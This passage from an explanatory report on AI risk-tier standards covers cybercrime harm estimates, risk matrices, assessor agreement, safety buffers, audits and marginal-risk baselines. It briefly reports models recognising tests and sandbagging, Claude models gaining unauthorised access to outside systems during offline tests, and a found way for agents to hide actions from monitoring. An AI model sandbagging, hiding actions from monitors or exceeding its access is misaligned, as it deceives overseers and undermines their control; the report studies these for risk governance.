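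Anterola and colleagues started instead with the total damage from cybercrime, estimated at $500 billion a year with a 90% confidence range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. In tests, Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. They estimated that such a model would add $67.9 billion a year in harm if anyone could use it through a public service.

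For comparison, the researchers used a reference level of $1 billion. To stay below it, the company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. The same model could therefore be unacceptable as a public product but acceptable inside the company, and a tier that describes only the model's abilities would not show this difference. Publishing the weights could be worse than offering a public service, because users could remove the safeguards and build the model into their own tools.

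The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves, including the effect of each kind of release, and describe the results as illustrative. The total is proportional to the $500 billion they started from. If they had used only the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, the added harm would have been about $2.3 billion. They also left out AI's help to defenders. Nearly three quarters of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. If defenders prevented 75% of the added harm from these crimes, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion.

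The claim that public release would exceed $1 billion is much more robust than the $67.9 billion figure. If the world's cybercrime losses start at $500 billion, the claim would be false only if the model added less than 0.2% to them. An assessor who doubts nearly every input could still accept that conclusion. The result for limited release to approved customers is less robust because it depends heavily on how well identity checks and monitoring work, and the public data on that may not exist.

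### How risk matrices can misrank risks

Many organisations rate likelihood and severity separately, as low or high for instance, and look up the combination in a coloured grid called a risk matrix instead of multiplying the two. Caputo and colleagues give an illustrative risk matrix, but they want every category to be based on numbers. The EU's Code of Practice is less strict because it accepts a matrix with verbal ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", according to Ziosi and colleagues.

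Cox's (2008) mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating and rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

In a simple risk matrix, a yearly probability above 50% and damage above $500 million might each count as high. A hazard is then high risk if both are high, medium risk if only one is, and low risk if neither is.

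| Hazard | Chance per year | Damage | Matrix rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $650 million | Medium | $65 million |
| B | 35% | $400 million | Low | $140 million |

The matrix puts A above B, although B's expected harm is more than twice as large. A regulator that followed the matrix and had enough staff to deal with only one of them would pick A and leave the larger expected harm unaddressed.

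This happens most easily when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. In a theoretical example, Cox assumed that likelihood and severity always add up to the same total. If that total is 0.75 in the matrix above, as it is for A and B when probability is a fraction and damage is in billions of dollars, every medium risk has an expected harm below $125 million and every low risk has at least that much. Someone who used the matrix to pick the greater expected harm from a medium risk and a low one would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. AI risks may well follow a similar pattern, since small frauds are far more common than attacks on a power grid.

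*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example that Cox and others based on an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, but the standard rates it as a medium risk because each spill is negligible, while it rates the second as a high risk. A tier standard could likewise underrate an AI model that helped thousands of people commit small frauds.

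In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested whether a risk matrix would misrank real risks, using data on 12 infections from blood transfusions in Canada. The more severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, and risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix ranked its low and medium risks in the right order. The researchers found misrankings only after they added hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not let them dictate the result.

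That is reasonable advice for a hospital with a long list of problems to discuss, but in a tier standard the tier itself triggers the safeguards, so the matrix would determine which safeguards apply. Krisper would replace matrices with full calculations. A fairly simple version for AI tiers is to multiply likelihood by severity before sorting hazards into tiers, so that the boundary between tiers is an amount of expected harm. Hazard B then always ranks at least as high as hazard A. Very different risks could still share a tier, but tenfold steps would limit how different they could be.

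This remedy needs numerical estimates of probability and damage. If assessors have only verbal ratings, converting "unlikely" to 1 and "severe" to 3 and multiplying them does not measure expected harm.

### What an estimate of expected harm can hide

Critics of quantitative tiers worry first about false precision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can conceal how uncertain it is, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of risk. In the ransomware case, if the number of attempts, the rise in the success rate and the damage could each be three times too high or too low, the $200 million of added harm could be anything from about $7 million to $5.4 billion. An official who saw only the $200 million figure would not know that the model might belong several tiers away.

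Supporters reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down. A company that chooses a capability threshold and safeguards has already accepted some level of risk, as Campos and colleagues argue, but outsiders can't see what that level is. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find where they disagree. Without them, two people who argue over whether a model is "dangerous" may never discover that they agree about its abilities but disagree about how many criminals would use it. This reply works only if companies publish the inputs and their ranges along with the total.

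A harder problem is that some harms don't fit the formula. Caputo and colleagues say that damage to fundamental rights or to the information people rely on seems inherently qualitative. Loss of control could in principle have a probability and a severity, but there is no record of past cases to estimate them from, and the possible outcomes range from trivial to catastrophic.

The method has so far failed even for biological weapons, which every major company tracks. Anterola and colleagues divided a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Most existing tests cover the first stage and the parts of a later one that depend on information. Researchers have no agreed AI tests for turning an agent into a weapon or releasing it, the two stages with the gravest potential consequences. The formula multiplies the chances of all the stages, so a guess at any one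 affects the whole result, and Anterola and colleagues declined to give a number.

As a compromise for harms whose severity is hard to measure, Campos and colleagues describe a scenario in words and limit only its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This avoids quantifying the harm, but "damage" is ambiguous. A 10% chance would be tolerable for a broken pump but far too high for a month without electricity. Scenario tiers therefore need a fairly exact description of the event's severity, and someone still has to estimate its probability.

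Expected harm also doesn't distinguish frequent, smaller losses from rare catastrophes. Suppose that one AI model helps criminals commit 100 frauds a year that cost $1 million each, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause a $1 trillion disaster. Both add $100 million of expected harm a year, so a tier based only on expected harm would treat them alike. Most people would want different safeguards for the two models, because the frauds are a manageable crime problem and the disaster would be among the worst in history.

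The estimates by Anterola and colleagues have this weakness, because most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes. Their $1 billion reference level comes from California's SB 53, which uses it for the damage from a single incident, so a model could exceed that level without any prospect of a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. Rare, enormous losses may account for much of the true average, and experts find them hard to imagine when giving a best guess and a range.

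Quantitative tiers can partly address this by setting two limits, one on expected harm and one on the chance of a loss above some very large amount. For example, a standard might allow up to $100 million of expected harm a year but no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing over $10 billion. The fraud model would pass, and the disaster model would fail because its chance of a loss that large is ten times too high. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer this kind of information. But the second limit depends on estimates of rare events, for which there is the least evidence.

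### The case for capability thresholds

These difficulties explain why companies still rely on capability thresholds. A tester can see whether a model succeeds at a task without knowing how many criminals there are or what a blackout costs, and another laboratory can repeat the test.

Anterola and colleagues work on expected harm, but they propose a capability threshold as the minimum for cyberattacks. A model would need stronger safeguards if it could complete the whole 32-step attack under fixed conditions. The lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate has to be above zero, and with the type of interval they chose, a single completion is enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while none of the earlier models in the comparison succeeded. The researchers stress that this threshold would stand even if all their dollar figures were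 wrong.

In April 2026 it would have applied to both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and restricted access to some of its abilities. Mythos Preview did better on the test but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic still limited the model's release.

The test conditions have to be part of any threshold, because a company could otherwise keep its model below the threshold by stopping the test early. Models did up to 59% better on the simulated attack when testers let them process ten times as much text, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. Success in a simulation is also only indirect evidence about crime, since the simulated network gives every model the same way in and real defenders change their defences.

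Capability tests have other limits, whatever the test conditions. Caputo and colleagues treat a test result as only a lower bound on what a model can do, which is one reason tiers need safety buffers. AI abilities are also uneven, so a model can fail a test of general hacking skill and still excel at the one step that has been holding criminals back. If a threshold depends only on whether a model can complete an attack, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts falls in the same tier as one that never fails.

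The two approaches can work well together. A standards body could use a risk model to set the capability threshold, and testers could then check only the capability. In the ransomware case, AI adds $100 million of harm when it raises the criminals' chance of getting into a network from 20% to 40%, which brings their overall chance of success to 2%. The standard could therefore set the threshold at 40%, and testers would not need to estimate anything about crime. If the number of attempts later doubled for reasons unrelated to AI, a 30% chance of getting in would be enough to add $100 million of harm. The standards body would then have to lower the threshold, and some models would move up a tier without having changed.

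## Would different assessors place the same model in the same tier?

If a standard sets its ransomware threshold at a 40% chance of getting into a network, and one laboratory measures 30% while another measures 50% on the same model, they will place the model in different tiers. The difference may be due to chance or to how each laboratory ran the test. Both may also have measured something that has little to do with ransomware.

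Statisticians call a test repeatable if the same team gets the same result when it retests a model in the same way. Assessors agree if different teams, working separately, reach the same result. A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

A repeatable test can still be invalid. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports an example that Anthropic gave in November 2026. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, even though it doesn't direct people in crisis to help. Different laboratories could run that test and all get the same misleading score.

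### Scoring agreement on ordered tiers

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of models that two assessors put in the same tier. But even assessors who guessed would sometimes agree, and this measure gives a disagreement between low and high the same weight as one between medium and high.

Weighted kappa accounts for both the distance between the assessors' tiers and the agreement expected by chance. It penalizes each disagreement, often by the square of the distance between the tiers, so a gap of one tier adds one point and a gap of two tiers adds four. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the assessors' total penalty to the total expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

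In this invented example, two pairs of assessors sort 30 models into low, medium and high tiers, and every assessor puts ten models in each one.

| | Pair A | Pair B | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier | 24 | 24 | 10 |
| One tier apart | 6 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Two tiers apart | 0 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Penalty points | 6 | 24 | 40 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0 |

Both pairs agree on 80% of the models. Pair B scores much lower because its disagreements are all between low and high.

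Kappa can mislead when nearly all models belong in one tier, which may well happen with advanced AI. Suppose two assessors sort 20 models into "high" and "not high". Each rates 19 models high, but they pick different models as the exception. They agree on 90% of the models, yet kappa is about −0.05, because two assessors who each rate 95% of models high would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. A standards body should therefore publish the full table of ratings along with the score. Unlike kappa, the table would show which assessor chose the lower tier in each disagreement. This matters for safety because placing a dangerous model in the lower tier is a much worse mistake than placing a harmless one in the high tier.

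### Why test results vary

Some of the variation is luck. In the simulated network attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, which is compatible with a rate from about 6% to 51%. If a tier starts at a measured success rate of 50% and a model's true rate is 40%, two laboratories that run ten attempts each have a 46% chance of putting the model on different sides of the threshold. With 100 attempts each, the chance falls to about 5%.

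Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability by writing better instructions, supplying software tools or allowing more attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten will usually fail a test that allows a single attempt, but it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Allowing more text per attempt can also affect the result, as it did in the network attack.

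Outside testers often have less time than they want. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's o3 in 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores.

Anthropic warned in its November advice that test results may depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on how testers arrange the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that designing such tests involves more choices than any single team can explore. When OpenAI brings in outside laboratories, it lets them use their own methods. This helps to find problems that the company's tests would miss, but it makes the results harder to compare.

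Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. Suppose a model could answer 60% of the questions in a 100-question exam without having seen them, but 30 of them appeared with their answers in its training data. It gets those 30 right, plus 60% of the other 70, and scores 72. Such a leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is if the exam tests dangerous knowledge, but safer than it is if the exam tests safeguards, because the model has been trained to refuse those exact requests.

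A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that this has happened in some scenarios and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The report also considers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model might do this because a person instructed it to, or on its own, for example to improve its chances of deployment. This problem was also METR's (2026) main disagreement with an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Repeating a test would not necessarily expose sandbagging, since a model that did it consistently would get the same low score everywhere and the laboratories would agree on a wrong result.

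Two teams sometimes test different versions of a model under the same name. Edwards reports that developers often give government testers a version with reduced safeguards or none, while the public uses a version with all of them. Companies also update models and the software around them after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) warns that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds.

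A faulty safeguard can go unnoticed for much longer than that. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that for eleven months Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic then retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who relied on the company's description of its safeguards would have underestimated the residual risk during those months.

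### What joint tests have found

Several governments have started to compare their testing methods. Institutes from countries including Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya belong to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which had held three joint exercises by the end of 2025. In the second, led by Singapore, the institutes tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI model used to grade the answers did not always agree with the human graders.

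The third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. Because tests of agents were so new, the participants concentrated on problems with the methods rather than the models' scores. They did not sort the models into risk tiers, so a weighted kappa can't be calculated from the exercise.

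A study to measure agreement between assessors could borrow its design from the CVSS experiment, in which people scored the same cases separately and some repeated the task months later. Each participating institute would first test the same models and assign tiers without seeing the others' answers. All the institutes would then receive the same test results and assign tiers again. Any disagreement in the second round would come from differences in judgement rather than testing.

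Judgement can matter a great deal, as METR and Anthropic found with the research threshold in Anthropic's policy, which is met if AI makes overall progress twice as fast. METR spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. Its main estimate, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. METR also thought that AI had caused most but not all of the acceleration, whereas the threshold counts only AI's contribution.

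METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's findings and Anthropic's policy as showing that the threshold had been crossed. Four days later, Anthropic concluded that its newest model did not meet it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Better data would reduce the uncertainty, but assessors would still have to agree on what the threshold means.

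### How large should a safety buffer be?

No testing programme will remove all these errors, so a standard needs a safety buffer, and the ransomware case shows how to calculate one. With its safeguard, the model added an estimated $40 million of harm a year, and the high tier started at $100 million. Suppose the true harm follows a lognormal distribution with the estimate as its median and a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 units. Errors in a lognormal distribution multiply instead of adding, so one standard deviation is a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, in either direction. That gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the true harm is between $13 million and $126 million a year.

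The threshold is 2.5 times the company's estimate, which is 0.40 log10 units above it, or 0.80 standard deviations. About 21% of a normal distribution is above that point, so there is about a one in five chance that the model belongs in the high tier.

If the standard allows only a 5% chance, the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard deviations below the threshold. That is 0.82 log10 units, or a factor of about 6.6, so the highest acceptable estimate is about $15 million. The company would have to accept the high tier or improve its safeguard to stop about 92.5% of the added successes, up from 80%.

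The size of the buffer depends heavily on how precise the estimates are.

| Standard deviation (log10 units) | Typical error | Chance that an estimate of $40 million hides more than $100 million | Highest estimate for a 5% chance | Highest estimate for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 6% | $39 million | $26 million |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 21% | $15 million | $7 million |
| 1 | 10 times | 35% | $2.3 million | $0.5 million |

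This kind of buffer gives companies a reason to pay for better tests, because a company that halved its measurement error could almost pass with its original estimate of $40 million. The last column suits the boundaries of more dangerous tiers, where Caputo and colleagues want wider buffers.

Nobody knows the standard deviation because AI assessors, unlike weather forecasters, don't have thousands of past forecasts to compare with what happened. The human and simulated experts in the SaferAI study sometimes differed more than tenfold on total risk, which suggests that 0.5 may be too low. Anthropic dropped its own sixfold buffer because of a similar problem.

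A buffer for random error also gives little protection if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If sandbagging or weak elicitation made all estimates three times too low, a model with an estimate of $15 million would have about a 24% chance of exceeding the threshold.

Companies could also defeat the buffer by choosing among assessors. Suppose a model's true harm is exactly $100 million, and assessors make independent errors with the spread used above. Each has a 5% chance of estimating $15 million or less. If the company privately hired five and published only the lowest estimate, it would have about a 23% chance of publishing one that low.

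### Who should check the company's answer?

A company can assess its own models without outsiders, as most do now. It has the best access to the models, the records and the people who built them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed example. In it, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of misalignment, the risk that AI systems act on goals their developers did not intend. Two of the report's four ratings were worse than in the previous one, though rud.is notes that neither was above "low".

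Companies can miss incidents even when they search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. The company searched about 141,000 records of test sessions and found three incidents. It found a fourth, in records the search had missed, because it was preparing material for METR, an outside organisation, to see. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

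A company could also pay an independent auditor, as it does for its accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI. Auditors would interview staff and examine the inside of models, training processes, and records of how the company makes decisions and allocates computing power. They would also choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's.

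The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. Like the Common Criteria levels, these describe how thorough the audit was, not how safe the product is. Level 1, which was best practice when the proposal was written, is the recommended minimum for advanced AI. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, so for now a tier assignment depends partly on the company's honesty.

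An auditor who depends on a client's fees may hesitate to put that client's model in a higher tier. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a separate body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but the proposed rules would also constrain their employers.

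### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR takes no payment for its assessments. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, donations fund it, but companies give it free access to their models. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could therefore still make its work harder.

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

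METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. A low rating that depends on limited abilities may not hold for the next model. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

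METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

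METR and Anthropic agreed on the level of risk each time. But METR saw Anthropic's rating and arguments before reaching its own view, so their agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than if they had worked separately, as assessors would in a study of agreement.

### Assessors inside the company and in government

An embedded assessor works inside a company and can examine its systems directly. Two researchers, one each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and worked on company devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They would have had trouble finding such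 a flaw from a written report. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public received only a broad summary.

Longer arrangements followed in the autumn. In October, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objects that Anthropic's arrangement falls far short of the standard of independence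 for bank examiners, because access still depends on company policy.

Giving assessors more access does not always let the public judge the result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, saying the details could help other developers move faster. This study was separate from the embedded arrangement. METR could say that redactions had affected its findings, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust. Companies also worry that assessors will carry secrets to rivals or be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

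Government testers can use secret knowledge about weapons and hostile groups that companies and auditors usually lack. In May 2026 CAISSI, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let it test models before and after release, partly in classified settings and with specialists from other agencies. But the public may never learn why a classified test put a model in a particular tier.

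| Assessor | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its own models, records and staff | It benefits from a lower tier |
| Paid auditor | Model internals, training and security records, staff interviews | It may want to keep the client |
| Embedded assessor | Continuing access to unreleased models, internal systems and staff | The company can restrict or end access |
| Government tester | Models without safeguards, before release, and classified information about threats | Its evidence may stay secret |

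A standard could have the company run the full set of tests, an outside assessor repeat a random sample, and a government institute handle the most dangerous material. Using the same assessor at several companies would also make them easier to compare, but any mistake in the assessor's method would affect all of them. METR did this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

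### Secret questions and open methods

Assessors have good reasons to keep test questions secret. Companies could train their models on published questions, and questions about biological weapons might help an attacker. But outsiders can't repeat a secret test or notice that a question is faulty. Confidentiality agreements caused a similar problem for Common Criteria.

A standard could publish its method and keep only the current questions secret. Laboratories would then know the instructions, tools, number of attempts, text budget and grading rules, and could practise on old questions. Anthropic also recommends that developers document their test settings, report statistical uncertainty and check AI graders against human experts. These measures could reduce most of the differences between laboratories that come from prompting and budgets.

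Tests that use secret questions need a separate check for leaks and inconsistent methods. A standards body could write 400 questions of similar difficulty and divide them at random between two institutes, which would not share them. If a model's true score is 60%, its results on the two halves should differ by less than about 10 percentage points in 95% of cases. A gap of 20 points would suggest that one set had leaked or that one institute had departed from the method. The check would miss a leak that affected both sets equally, so the institutes would have to replace questions regularly.

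Companies should also be able to challenge a result. Brundage and colleagues want them to have a formal chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. If the questions are secret, a small panel could examine the disputed ones in confidence, and the institute could replace them and then publish those that are safe to release.

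## Who decides how much risk each tier allows?

Even if every laboratory agreed that a new model would add $40 million a year to the damage from ransomware, a standards body would still have to decide whether that is too much. Further tests can't settle this, because the answer depends on who would lose the money, whether they agreed to the risk, and what they or anyone else would get in return. A hospital that might lose its records and a software company that would spend less on programmers could accept the same estimate and reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong about the facts.

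### How other industries set a limit

In most dangerous industries, a government agency decides how much risk to allow. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that agencies commonly define the acceptable risk after weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers, and that developers then have to show that their products are safe enough. The table combines their nuclear figures with others that Ziosi and colleagues collected.

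| Field | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing: at most 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core: below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Large radioactive release: below 1 in a million |
| French nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core: 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| British nuclear power | Risk of death per plant per year: unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
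| European transport | No more risk than the existing state of the art |

A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at the aviation limit would have one such failure about every 20 years. French and American regulators chose different limits for core damage, although it is equally dangerous in both countries. The French limit is ten times stricter.

Britain's two figures are far apart, and a plant whose risk falls between them must reduce it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must keep adding safeguards until it can show that the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes. Inspectors judge each plant separately, so two plants can both comply at different levels of risk.

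The transport rule is called GAMAB, the initials of a French phrase meaning "globally at least as good". It compares a new system only with what people already use, without setting a figure for acceptable risk.

These tests can disagree about the same risk. For example, a new railway line might have 100,000 regular passengers, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying on it in a year. That means two deaths a year on average. The old line had half the risk. Platform doors would save one life a year on the new line.

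| Test | Result for the new line |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 | Passes, with a fifth of the permitted risk |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fails if the doors cost £1 million a year, but probably passes without them if they cost £500 million |
| No worse than the existing system | Fails, because it is twice as dangerous as the old line |

If the old line's risk had been 1 in 4,000, a new line with a risk of 1 in 8,000 would satisfy the French rule but exceed the fixed limit. An engineer could measure both lines perfectly and still not know which test to apply.

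### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many AI companies make a comparison like the one in the French rule. They estimate a model's marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk under some baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this generally sensible and notes that marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk. If criminals can already get the same help cheaply elsewhere, withholding one more model protects hardly anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this idea to models whose weights anyone can download. Those that surpass the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, while those far behind would get a simplified evaluation.

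But a new train usually replaces an old one whose risk passengers have tolerated for years, whereas companies usually add a new AI model to those already in use. In most cases, nobody outside the companies ever decided that the risk from the existing models was acceptable.

Companies can measure the risk a model adds against the world before modern AI, or against a baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently specify which they use. Suppose a company may release any model that adds no more than $50 million a year of expected harm to what existing models already cause, and each new model adds $40 million. Every release would pass, and after ten the total would be $400 million. A limit of $100 million above the pre-AI world would have stopped the third release.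 Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk keeps rising undetected.

Limits set as a percentage of existing risk compound with each release. If each model may add 20%, ten releases multiply the risk by about six. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

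Some companies also compare themselves with their competitors. According to GovAI, several safety frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Under its framework, Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models with published weights. Stelling and colleagues object that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies accept.

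Judging each company only by the risk it adds to what others already pose can leave every company with poor safeguards. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models with equally poor safeguards, and a criminal can use either. If one company improves its safeguards, the criminal switches to the other and the harm stays the same. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its poor safeguards add no marginal risk, even though the two together are responsible for all the harm.

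A baseline can also disappear. A company might publish a model's weights because a rival's online service offers the same abilities. If the rival withdraws that service a week later, nobody can recall the weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore argues that companies should not justify publishing weights by comparison with their own previous open release, a practice it calls a "slippery slope".

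*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that loss of control has no ordinary baseline, because the danger does not exist without AI. A strict version of the French rule would allow no such risk, but a company that used its competitors' models as the baseline could allow quite a lot.

A tier standard could avoid most of these problems by setting one early baseline for every company, as OpenAI does for its own High biology tier by using the tools of 2021. The standards body could publish one agreed estimate of the risk at that baseline, so testers would not have to recreate it. Companies could still report how much risk a model adds beyond current models, but this would not decide its tier.

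### Limits on one model do not limit the total

Even a fixed baseline would apply to one model at a time, so total risk could grow with the number of models while every company complied. Suppose the standard allows each model a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and 50 models are in use, all at the limit. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.5% a year and 4.9% over ten years. With 200 models, the ten-year figure is 18%.

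A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, attacks the concept of marginal risk with an example from biology. In the example, a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Ten laboratories like that would have about a 70% chance of starting at least one within a year. It would be odd for any of them to defend itself by saying that the other nine are just as dangerous.

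Judging a developer by its marginal risk makes it look safer when its rivals are more reckless. The post assumes that one developer's marginal risk is only 3 to 10 times lower than the total, because there are only 3 to 10 leading developers. A commenter disagrees, and imagines three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. Two of them together already have a 96% chance, so the third raises the total by only 3.2 percentage points, to 99.2%. If the other two were perfectly safe, the third would add the full 80 points.

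Adding up the risks can also exaggerate the total. A ransomware gang with one good model may gain little from a second, so two models that would each add $100 million in harm on their own may add only $110 million together. Accidents in which AI systems escape control may add up more fully, since each developer can have its own accident. Anyone who wants to limit the total therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of harm.

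The alternative is to set a limit on total risk and divide it among the models. If society accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year and there are 20 models, each could have a limit of 1 in 20,000. But if another 20 models appeared, the limit would fall to 1 in 40,000, and older models could exceed it without having changed. Someone would have to choose between tightening everyone's limit and keeping new companies out. No company can make that choice for its competitors, and a private standards body would find the choice very hard to defend.

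The risks of a single model also need to be added together. Ziosi and colleagues report that safety frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to combine them. A model just below the limit for each of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would pass all three checks, although its total risk could be nearly three times that of a model with only one of those dangers.

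### More than 50 people, or $1 billion

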